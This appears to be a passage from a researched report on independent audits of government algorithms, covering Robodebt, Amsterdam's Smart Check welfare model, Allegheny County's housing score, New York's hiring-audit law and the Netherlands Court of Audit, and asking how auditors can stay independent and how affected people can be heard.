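The Ombudsman also investigated, and found in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official in the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during that investigation. The scheme resumed and continued to create debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, about two and a half years after PwC stopped work.

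Robodebt ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, wrote in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on averaging and settled a class action. According to the Royal Commission's report, extracted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each. It also wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission also recorded that some people with alleged debts had died by suicide.

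Crikey reported that PwC agreed in 2023 to repay its whole fee and parted ways with a partner who had given evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. In 2024, the department responsible for the TCF hired a consultancy for a review.

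### Scope, speed, publication and remedy

| | DUO | Targeted Compliance Framework | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The risk score and the whole checking process | The software, compared with policy and business rules | The department's process, without the accuracy of averaging |
| Time taken | About 8 months to the first reports | About 6 months | About 3½ months to the last draft |
| Publication | Sent to parliament in March 2024 | Published in August 2025, corrected twice | No final report, and the draft emerged through a public inquiry |
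| Remedy for people affected | Reversal of all financial measures from 2012 to June 2023 | No repayments from the review itself | Refunds and cancelled debts, after legal advice and a class action |
| Fee repaid by the auditor | None | The final instalment | All of it |

PwC's review in Australia was the fastest but did the least for the people affected, in large part because its job was to make the process work better, even though the team had direct access to staff and data. In the Netherlands, PwC had to explain how DUO had treated students, so it also examined the staff who picked students after the software had scored them. A review of the software alone would have missed their part in the discrimination. Deloitte's brief was closer to a review of software alone. Deloitte could show that a rule had no clear legal source, but working out who had lost money because of that rule would also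 require individual case records.

The Dutch minister stopped the risk model before the auditors started, so no more students were subjected to it during the eight-month audit. The Australian employment department had stopped some benefit cancellations before it hired Deloitte, but left automatic suspensions in place. Robodebt's managers treated the review of their scheme as a way to get it running again.

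The public reports on DUO led to an apology on the day of their release, but students waited another eight months for the decision on repayments. Deloitte's report was also public, and outsiders used it to find errors that both the firm and the department had missed. PwC's 2017 draft on Robodebt was not public, so outsiders could not check it in the same way.

In both cases where people got money back, the government first accepted that its method was unlawful and then reversed every decision based on it. This was much quicker than reopening hundreds of thousands of files to find out who had owed money. The agencies could do this because they could tell which decisions had come from the faulty method. An agency that keeps no record of how its tool contributed to each decision would have to investigate case by case, or leave people to prove the mistake themselves.

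## What do the people being scored say, and do audits hear them?

Some homeless people in Allegheny County told county staff what they thought of the housing score before it went live. The Department of Human Services' *Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) covers five groups that staff held in January and February 2020 with 29 people living in shelters. Eticas's audit describes no interviews with homeless people.

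Four shelter providers helped the county find participants and lent it rooms. Two groups were for single people, including the chronically homeless, two were for young people, and one was for families. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received a $15 gift card. Because everyone came from a shelter, the county did not hear from people sleeping outdoors or in cars, who are also the most likely to be missing from its records.

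The participants disliked the old questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT. They found it long and repetitive, and several had watched older people lose patience with it, including one who hung up the phone. People who had experienced trauma did not want to keep retelling their story to strangers. Questions about sex, hospital stays, risky behaviour and family upset them most. Overall, they preferred the new process, as long as the county's records were accurate and the score was not biased.

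They wanted to be able to check those records. One woman who had recently moved from another state pointed out that the county might have little or nothing on her. Others feared that the score would rest on stereotypes. For example, the record might not show whether someone went to a hospital for treatment or just for shelter. The participants also saw an advantage in the old questionnaire because everyone had to answer the same questions.

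The staff's guide also included a question about what it would mean to someone to know they were at the bottom of the waiting list. The county's findings include no answers to it.

The complaints about the questionnaire are specific enough to be convincing. The preference for the new score is weaker evidence, because county employees ran the sessions and their script included the department's view that the new process would be easier and less stressful. The script also included a claim that experts had been "very supportive so far". People hoping for a home from the county may have been reluctant to disagree, although the consent form included a promise that refusing to take part would not affect their services.

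In its reply, the county pointed to AccessMyInfo, a portal where clients can view their records and report mistakes, and to the alternative questions for people with little data. It also wrote that an independent assessment had found the AHA more accurate than the questionnaire, but Eticas had not tested the questionnaire. The county promised that workers would keep using "clinical judgment" when setting priorities.

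### Comic strips about a housing algorithm

Kuo, Jones and colleagues asked more detailed questions about a housing score that had been in use for over two years (*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, 2023). They call it the "Housing Allocation Algorithm" and do not name the county, but it is almost certainly the AHA. It predicts the same three events as the AHA, their description of it comes from Allegheny County's documents, and they once write "alt AHA" instead of the pseudonym. The participants were therefore discussing the version that did not yet predict homelessness.

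The researchers spoke to 21 people: 12 who were or had been homeless, five who worked for non-profit services and four county outreach workers. They met each person individually, for 108 minutes on average, and paid them $60 per session. They used eight comic strips, one for each stage of building and running the tool. Each strip introduced a decision, such as which events should count as harm, and had a blank panel for the participant's own idea. The researcher then shared earlier participants' comments and, finally, what the county had done.

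The drawings helped people who had difficulty reading, and an invented character let participants discuss homelessness without describing their own lives. County staff checked that the strips were accurate. The blank panel also made participants form an opinion before they heard the county's, which the focus groups had not required.

Some participants objected to ranking people at all, because they considered housing a right. *The Hunger Games of Homeless Services*, an article in the San Francisco street paper Street Sheet, makes a similar argument about coordinated entry, the process of assessing and ranking homeless people. It quotes Joe Wilson, who runs a local charity, calling this "a classic case of shrinking the problem to fit the solution". Measuring the score's errors can't address this objection, since even a perfect score would leave most applicants without a home. But while the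 shortage lasts, the county would have to choose between people even without the score.

Others accepted ranking but questioned the three events. One service provider thought hospital stays and jail bookings measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. The higher death rate among people with top scores suggests that the events capture some real danger, but it doesn't show that they capture the danger to people who avoid institutions.

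A county worker explained how the score could miss a person who visits the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The worker thought this person's health had probably got worse, but the county's records would show fewer visits. If the person then got a low score and stayed away from hospitals, a test of error rates would count the prediction as correct.

Participants also explained why people stay away. One man went to a hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times. A woman said staff had suspected her of wanting opioids and failed to diagnose her cancer. A worker and a provider said that medical outreach teams and free clinics do not track people's records. The provider also said that victims of domestic violence may give false details so that an abuser cannot find them. Eticas lacked this kind of evidence from outside the county's records,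 but 21 interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

Auditors could test some of the other criticisms. One provider believed that a young woman newly on the street would score near the bottom, while someone who had been homeless for years and was safer would score higher. Comparing false negative rates by length of homelessness would help test this, but Eticas did not report such a comparison. Several participants doubted that old data could predict outcomes in a changed world. Their doubt was reasonable, because the version then in use was trained on pre-pandemic records.

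Participants disagreed about whether the score should consider race. One provider asked how a score could be fair if it ignored race, given the discrimination that Black people face. Several homeless participants, including one who was African American, wanted the county to leave race out. Anyone who asks the community what an audit should count as fair may get both answers.

### How staff use the score and work around it

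The outreach workers described less freedom to use their judgement than the county had promised. One told Kuo and colleagues that the developers had warned a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". If a score seemed too low, this worker could ask the alternative questions and use the second score, but said "we're really not supposed to do that". The worker could also ask the county to consider someone individually. They had done so for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3.

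This may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues found staff using the alternative questions more often than the developers had expected. Some of those cases may have been informal appeals against a low score. If so, an applicant's chances depended on meeting a worker willing to bend the rules, and perhaps on knowing how to answer. One formerly homeless participant said they got housing by being "a really good test taker".

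Staff asked White applicants these questions more often than they asked Black applicants, and White applicants' thinner records may not fully explain the difference. To rule out favouritism, an auditor would need to know why staff used the questions in each case. Records of the score and the final decision, which Eticas recommended keeping, would not be enough.

A high score could also lead to the wrong kind of help. Another county worker said that some people who scored a 10 went into rapid rehousing because it had more vacancies, and that they had traumatic experiences there with too little support. An audit of the score would count these people as correctly identified.

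These problems matter more as agencies move from fixed eligibility categories to algorithmic ranking, a shift that *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes. The memo *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) calls for closer study of how front-line workers put these systems into practice, drawing on research by Tracey and Patricia Garcia into that work.

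Officials can be more enthusiastic about such tools. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 policymakers in Los Angeles, some of whom had been homeless. The policymakers welcomed the idea of an AI tool for matching people to housing if it was carefully designed and worked alongside human decision-makers. In the existing system, officials withheld some information from clients, partly to manage expectations and partly to prevent them from "gaming" the process.

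That concern is reasonable when a score depends on what people say about themselves. It is a weaker reason for secrecy about the AHA, because most applicants cannot easily change their hospital and jail records. The tool that Johnston and colleagues discussed with the policymakers would put each client in a queue, so the client or a caseworker could know the client's place in line and perhaps an estimated wait. Allegheny County had asked its focus groups about similar information.

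### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In Amsterdam, a council that represented welfare recipients gave formal advice on a scoring tool, Smart Check, while the city was still building it. The tool was meant to select welfare applications for the city to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its start in 2019.

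Smart Check was meant to bother fewer people by flagging fewer applications, and to find more of the serious errors. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations.

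The Participation Council had up to 15 members, among them benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 it advised them to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's account of the project, lists three objections:

- Treating traits such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because few applications were irregular. (The council's letter put fraud at around 3%.)
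- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded mainly to the first objection. It removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about benefits. But two of the council's objections were to the city doing this at all, which changing the variables could not address.

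Experts responded more favorably, and the city's data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (2025) describes the commission as an external panel with expertise in law, ethics and technology that publishes its advice and minutes. Its advice on the welfare model dates from May 2023, when, by the city's account, the pilot had already begun.

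Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, also advised the city and agreed with the Participation Council. He warned that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a whole might still leave it biased against migrant women, for example. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, because it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the project enough to justify that risk.

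### What the bias tests found

The city first tested Smart Check on about a year of recent applications. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures in the table are for this first model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An applicant counts as wrongly flagged if there was no good reason to investigate.

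| Share wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Of those the model flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the second, the false positive rate, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 70% more likely to be investigated than Dutch ones. Dutch applicants were worse off by the third. The people facing investigation had an interest in which measure the city used, but the Participation Council had stopped working on the project before these results came in.

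To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases with serious errors, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the opposite among cases without errors. The gap in wrongly flagged applicants almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists this advantage and leaves out the pilot's results.

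In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was barely better than the old process at finding applications with real problems.

The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they published the code and figures behind it. The city could also compare the model only with an earlier period, because the model had replaced the old selection method during the pilot.

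On bias, however, "inconclusive" fairly describes the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (an invented figure) and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% interval for that 2.2-percentage-point gap would run from about 1 point higher for men to 5 points higher for women. A pilot of this size could easily produce such a gap by chance.

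### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council endorsed his decision on April 17, 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, but the pilot's results were the immediate reason it did. Stopping did not make the process fair, because the city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and its own test had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The city has promised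 a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January, before the April vote. The municipality said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It planned to consult organisations representing benefit recipients until it had a replacement. Former members cannot join the new Advisory Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The same rule stops people who leave the new council from rejoining, so it looks more like a term limit than a punishment, but it still excludes the people who know most about Smart Check.

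### Who should choose an audit's questions?

Some researchers think that affected people should help set an audit's questions, including whether the agency should use the tool at all. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) argues that affected people can uncover harms that technical benchmarks miss. It cites PHAWM, a project that develops methods for people without AI expertise to audit AI systems. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), community members with no training in auditing used a list of possible harms and guided questions to identify concrete problems, though only in hypothetical scenarios. The comic strips also helped people identify concrete problems, in that case with a tool that was in use to decide who got housing.

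A stronger argument is that affected people need to be involved before the agency builds anything. A bias test doesn't check whether a tool is needed, but a good result can make the tool look justified even when nobody has asked that question. Kuo and colleagues note that once an agency has spent money on a system, its developers may prefer small changes to large ones. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council questioned the whole project, and the city deleted some variables. Affected people are seldom involved that early. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people.

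Agencies may also stop listening to feedback once an algorithm is in use. A service provider in the comic-strip study recalled discussing changes to the old questionnaire with the county at least once a year, and said there was no such opportunity with the algorithm. One county worker doubted that clients could give useful feedback on the algorithm, as opposed to the housing programmes, but the study is good evidence that they can.

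The best argument for a narrow technical audit is that other people can check its results. Because Eticas defined its false negative rates exactly, readers can recalculate the gaps between groups and dispute its conclusions, which they couldn't do with a general judgement that a tool is desirable. Tests can also reveal things that nobody predicted. The Participation Council expected Smart Check to be biased, but only measurements showed that the first version was biased against migrants and that the pilot had the opposite bias.

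A narrow scope also means auditors don't have to decide who speaks for everyone else. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawaii, found that people with deeper local knowledge recognised harms that recent arrivals did not. It recommends that auditors record their reasoning and discuss disagreements instead of treating them as errors. That would improve an audit, but elected officials, not participants or auditors, would still have the authority to decide whether a city should score welfare applicants.

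Affected people and auditors can be reconciled more easily on how to test a tool than on whether to use it. Affected people can suggest which groups and failures to look for, and auditors can turn those suggestions into measurements. Whether to use the tool is a political decision, so auditors should explicitly leave that question to elected officials and not imply that a low error rate settles it.

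In 2023, Amsterdam's public audit office examined the city's rules for managing algorithms and how those rules worked for three algorithms. It found that the rules adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. It also told the city's executive to make decisions about fairness itself, and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive accepted this advice in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter sent the month before Smart Check ended. It rejected a ban on algorithms and argued that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms.

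Eticas went further in its audit of VioGén by working with a network of women who had survived domestic violence, but without case records its statistics were weak. The investigation of Smart Check had better data. The journalists interviewed welfare advocates and critics, and designed tests that the city ran on its confidential records. The city returned only totals, so the journalists had to trust it, though it could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. But welfare recipients did not design the tests, which compared groups by only one trait at a time, so de Zwart's question about migrant women remains unanswered.

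## Can an auditor chosen by the agency be independent?

Allegheny County chose Eticas, supplied the records for the tests and decided to publish the report. An auditor in that position has reasons to be lenient. The agency can pick a firm it expects to be friendly, narrow the questions, hold back data and hire someone else next time. Even an honest auditor can be influenced, because an audit involves many judgement calls. For example, Eticas could have set the threshold for a problematic gap between women and men at 25% instead of 50%, and nobody could have proved either choice wrong.

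### Evidence from other kinds of inspection

Most of the evidence on this argument comes from inspections of factories, cars and company accounts, which Raji and colleagues reviewed for lessons about algorithms. They cite a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the firm they inspected. The trial also assigned these auditors to factories at random and had others recheck some of their readings, so the source of the money may not explain the whole improvement.

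Letting people choose their inspector also lowers standards. Car owners tend to pick lenient inspectors and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Stations therefore have a reason to pass cars that should fail.

Hoping for further work can also make an auditor less independent. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later, but another study found no such drop in expert reports on takeovers. This concern applies most to firms such as Deloitte and PwC, which sell governments many things besides audits.

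Clients can also influence an audit by shaping its questions and data. An academic who studied PwC's inspections of suppliers found that the inspections missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, helped to frame the questions for its own audit, and several of its employees co-wrote the resulting study. In Allegheny County, the tool's developers suggested the cutoffs that Eticas used, which may have been sensible but gave the developers a part in testing their own tool.

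Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the client picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has to do little about the results.

These findings may not fully apply to government, because a housing department that fails an audit keeps its clients, while a factory that fails an inspection can lose money. But officials also have reputations to protect, and a bad result may mean repaying money or abandoning a policy. Officials edited PwC's presentation on Robodebt even though they had no sales to lose.

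### The case for hired auditors

Hired auditors can often get records that outsiders can't. Of the two teams that audited RisCanvi, the risk score used in Catalan prisons, only Dribia had the case files needed to calculate error rates.

Dribia's report also shows that a paid auditor can deliver bad news. The reports on the Dutch student grant checks and Australia's jobseeker penalties do too, but in those cases the problems were already public or the client already had doubts, so a mild report would have been hard to believe.

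A firm known for soft audits may lose clients who want a credible audit. This risk protects the public only if outsiders can tell a soft audit from a thorough one, which usually requires a published report. Eticas's published tables, for example, let readers calculate the gap between women and men. An agency that can keep the report private can avoid this check.

Uninvited auditors have their own incentives. They may need publicity or funders' approval, and a finding of bias attracts more attention than a finding that the data were too poor to judge. The Spanish interior ministry had no influence over Eticas's audit of VioGén, yet some of the audit's claims went well beyond its evidence.

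### What auditors told researchers

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on algorithm audits or related matters. They held ten interviews with leaders in the field and received 152 replies to a survey. Of the respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit and 90 were in the United States.

The researchers asked auditors what they needed and did not have. The table shows some of the answers from the 43 who responded.

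| Unmet need | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before launch | 53% |
| Access to reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Freedom to publish a report | 37% |

Most of the auditors surveyed (80%) had recommended changes that the client did not make. Of all respondents, 89% agreed that companies ignore ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

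The answers about access weaken the case for hiring auditors. No internal auditor lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of hired auditors and 50% of those without a contract did. These two groups had at most 16 and 11 members, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Auditors without a contract may also choose projects where they can get data. Still, a contract does not guarantee access, so an auditor should negotiate for it before signing.

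When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, only seven provided any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing these. But the people respondents most often named as the best auditors had all published at least one audit. This gives some support to the argument from reputation, although people are unlikely to admire audits they haven't seen.

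The survey mainly covers companies' algorithms and relies on what auditors say about themselves. It cannot show whether hired auditors reach more lenient conclusions than others would from the same data.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The audit tests for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The law mainly concerns private companies, but it also covers city agencies, according to *Auditing Work* (2024). The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

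For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to certain software and lets employers judge whether theirs is covered. But that discretion also makes the law easy to avoid. An employer with a bad audit result could decide that the law did not apply, so the published audits may show better results than the average audit.

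Publication grew slowly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) records 19 published audits in the first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, for the whole city. They note that even some of the auditors who do this work have argued that it is not a full evaluation of a hiring tool. The reports consist of statistics on how groups fare, and a tool could treat every group alike while picking poor candidates from all of them.

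Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller criticised how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints and checked compliance. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144*, a web page from a firm that sells the audits the law requires. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm also sells the audits and stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

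Langley also reports that three firms produced more than half of the published audits. This could make auditors more independent, because a firm with many clients depends less on each one. It could also make them less independent, because a harsh audit of one client might deter others from hiring the firm.

If a similar law for public agencies named the tools it covered, agencies could not exempt themselves, but the law would still need a regulator willing to read the reports.

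### Accrediting auditors

Under accreditation, a recognised body checks auditors' training and methods and can remove those who fall short. Raji and colleagues examined American third-party audit schemes and found that all those in which the inspected firm chose and paid the auditor used accreditation, including the schemes for children's products and organic food. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approves a supplier later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning.

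Training improves inspections. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. The evidence for compulsory state licences is weaker. Several studies of accountants and one of dentists found that stricter licensing rules did not improve quality.

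Accreditation does more to ensure that auditors are competent than that they are independent, because an accredited auditor may still want the agency's next contract. Membership of an established profession does not prevent carelessness either, as Deloitte's false references in Australia showed. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked formal accreditation among the bottom three of 13 regulatory priorities, although the researchers recommended considering it.

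It would also matter who sets the entry requirements for auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that established audit firms, standards bodies and investors are likely to shape what auditing becomes. These groups might set requirements that a small non-profit could not afford to meet. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists.

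### A board that assigns auditors

Taking the choice of auditor away from the agency would directly address the conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay the auditor. An oversight board could also discipline auditors, require clients to change auditors after some years, and ban auditors from selling other services to those clients.

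Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Auditors subject to the board's inspection produce better audits than those who are not. But American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the board is a precedent only for supervising auditors. The Gujarat trial is a closer precedent for assigning them, as are American nursing home inspections, where the regulator chooses and pays the inspectors.

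The New York market shows why a board might restrict what auditors sell besides audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to help employers comply with Local Law 144. Selling such software is legitimate, but a firm that also audited the employers using it would partly be judging its own work.

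Requiring agencies to change auditors periodically has less support. A new auditor brings a fresh perspective but has to learn the system, and results from studies of financial auditors are mixed on whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Allegheny County's tool is so complex that a returning auditor would have had a real advantage, but the county lists no second audit.

A board for government algorithms would also face a difficulty that a board for companies does not, because it would itself be a public body. To be independent, it would have to answer to the legislature and have a budget that the audited agencies could not cut. It would also need a legal right to data, or the agency could still control the audit by withholding records.

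### Fixed standards

If auditors have to use the same tests and thresholds, they have less room to favour a client. Most currently design their own, and only 7% of the auditors in the 2022 survey used a standard framework and set of tools. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes that they test against criteria fixed in advance, as financial auditors do. Raji and colleagues report that when Belgium replaced some discretion in its financial audits with rules, errors fell and auditors became more independent. They also cite evidence that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes without thinking.

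A standard can also require a poor measure. Under New York's rules, audits of software that scores candidates compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The required ratio is 50% ÷ 50%, or 1, so men and women appear to be treated equally. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview. The same test would be just as misleading for a housing score, since only people near the top get a place. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, but anyone can check their argument.

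The New York rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what other evidence to collect or how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They also don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer could therefore choose the auditor whose approach suits it best.

In the 2022 survey, 47% of practitioners wanted regulation to define exactly what an audit involves, and 53% preferred general standards. For government tools, a reasonable compromise would be to require error rates for each group at the cutoff the agency uses, along with the number of people each rate is based on. Auditors could then add whatever other tests the tool needs.

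### A duty to publish

Compulsory publication would prevent the agency from withholding a report. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents favoured it in some form, with 42% preferring full disclosure and 39% preferring disclosure of key figures only.

Raji and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, with at least a summary of each. A register would make a missing audit obvious. New York instead lets employers post results on their own websites, so researchers had to search hundreds of sites by hand.

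Evidence from restaurants suggests that requiring agencies to publish audit results would bring modest benefits at best. One study found that food businesses complied better when inspection results were public, but others found no benefit. Some inspectors inflated grades when restaurants had to display them. A publication requirement could similarly tempt agencies to order easier audits, so it would work best alongside fixed tests.

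Readers also have to check what agencies publish, and they can find mistakes like those in the Eticas report only if the auditor releases the underlying counts.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit

A state audit office chooses its own targets, and the agencies it examines do not pay it. The Netherlands Court of Audit has used this position more systematically than most audit offices. In 2021 it consulted government organisations and developed a list of basic requirements for algorithms, because the government had none. The list covers governance, data and models, privacy, and IT security.

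The following year the Court applied it to nine algorithms in use. It chose them for their level of risk and their effect on people and businesses. They included both simple and complex systems from several areas of government. The results in the table come from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and the accompanying news release.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
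|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several counts, including unclear duties after outsourcing |
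| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no way to verify the results independently |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for Covid-19 business support | Failed on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Failed on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed on IT controls |

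Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An employee or intruder could therefore have changed or leaked records without anyone noticing.

A failure here means that an organisation lacked adequate safeguards, not that its algorithm had harmed anyone. The Court would have had to examine the algorithm more deeply to say whether the police system used discriminatory criteria, as the justice minister told parliament in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer. Eticas's audit in Allegheny County, by contrast, measured errors by group but gave little information about security or who was responsible for what.

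The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems. But the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The justice minister also objected to the test, arguing in a later answer in the Tweede Kamer (2022) that the Court had applied the general privacy law, although a separate law governs police data. The police had concluded that, under that law, the crime forecasting system did not need a formal assessment of its privacy risks. This is a fair objection to part of the audit, but the police had not done enough to find out whether the system was biased, whichever law applied.

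The police kept using the system for three and a half years after it failed the audit. They withdrew it from December 1, 2025, after one of their own regular evaluations, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid El Abassi*, the justice minister, van Weel (2026), wrote that the system no longer met current standards, that its practical benefit was unclear and that repairing it was not worth the effort. Van Weel attributed the decision to an overhaul of AI governance that the police had begun about 18 months earlier, and did not mention the Court. The audit may have contributed to that overhaul.

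### Later Dutch audits and undisclosed tools

The Court has examined algorithms every year since 2022, usually three at a time, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work at the Court, explain its method in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The auditors read documents, hold interviews and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. Taking into account context and any other protections, they then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high and decide whether the algorithm complies.

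Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen say that the audits have made government use AI more responsibly and that organisations now document their use of personal data much better. That is plausible, but they are judging their own employer's work, and better documentation does not necessarily make decisions fairer.

In 2026 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) returned to the police to examine iTrechter, which searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns of suspected crime. The Court tested 48 risks and reported in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each search profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year.

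However, the police had not done a privacy assessment that the Court considered legally required, and their approval process did not address indirect discrimination. They also kept no record of what happened after iTrechter flagged a vehicle, so even an independent auditor with full access could not have calculated its error rate.

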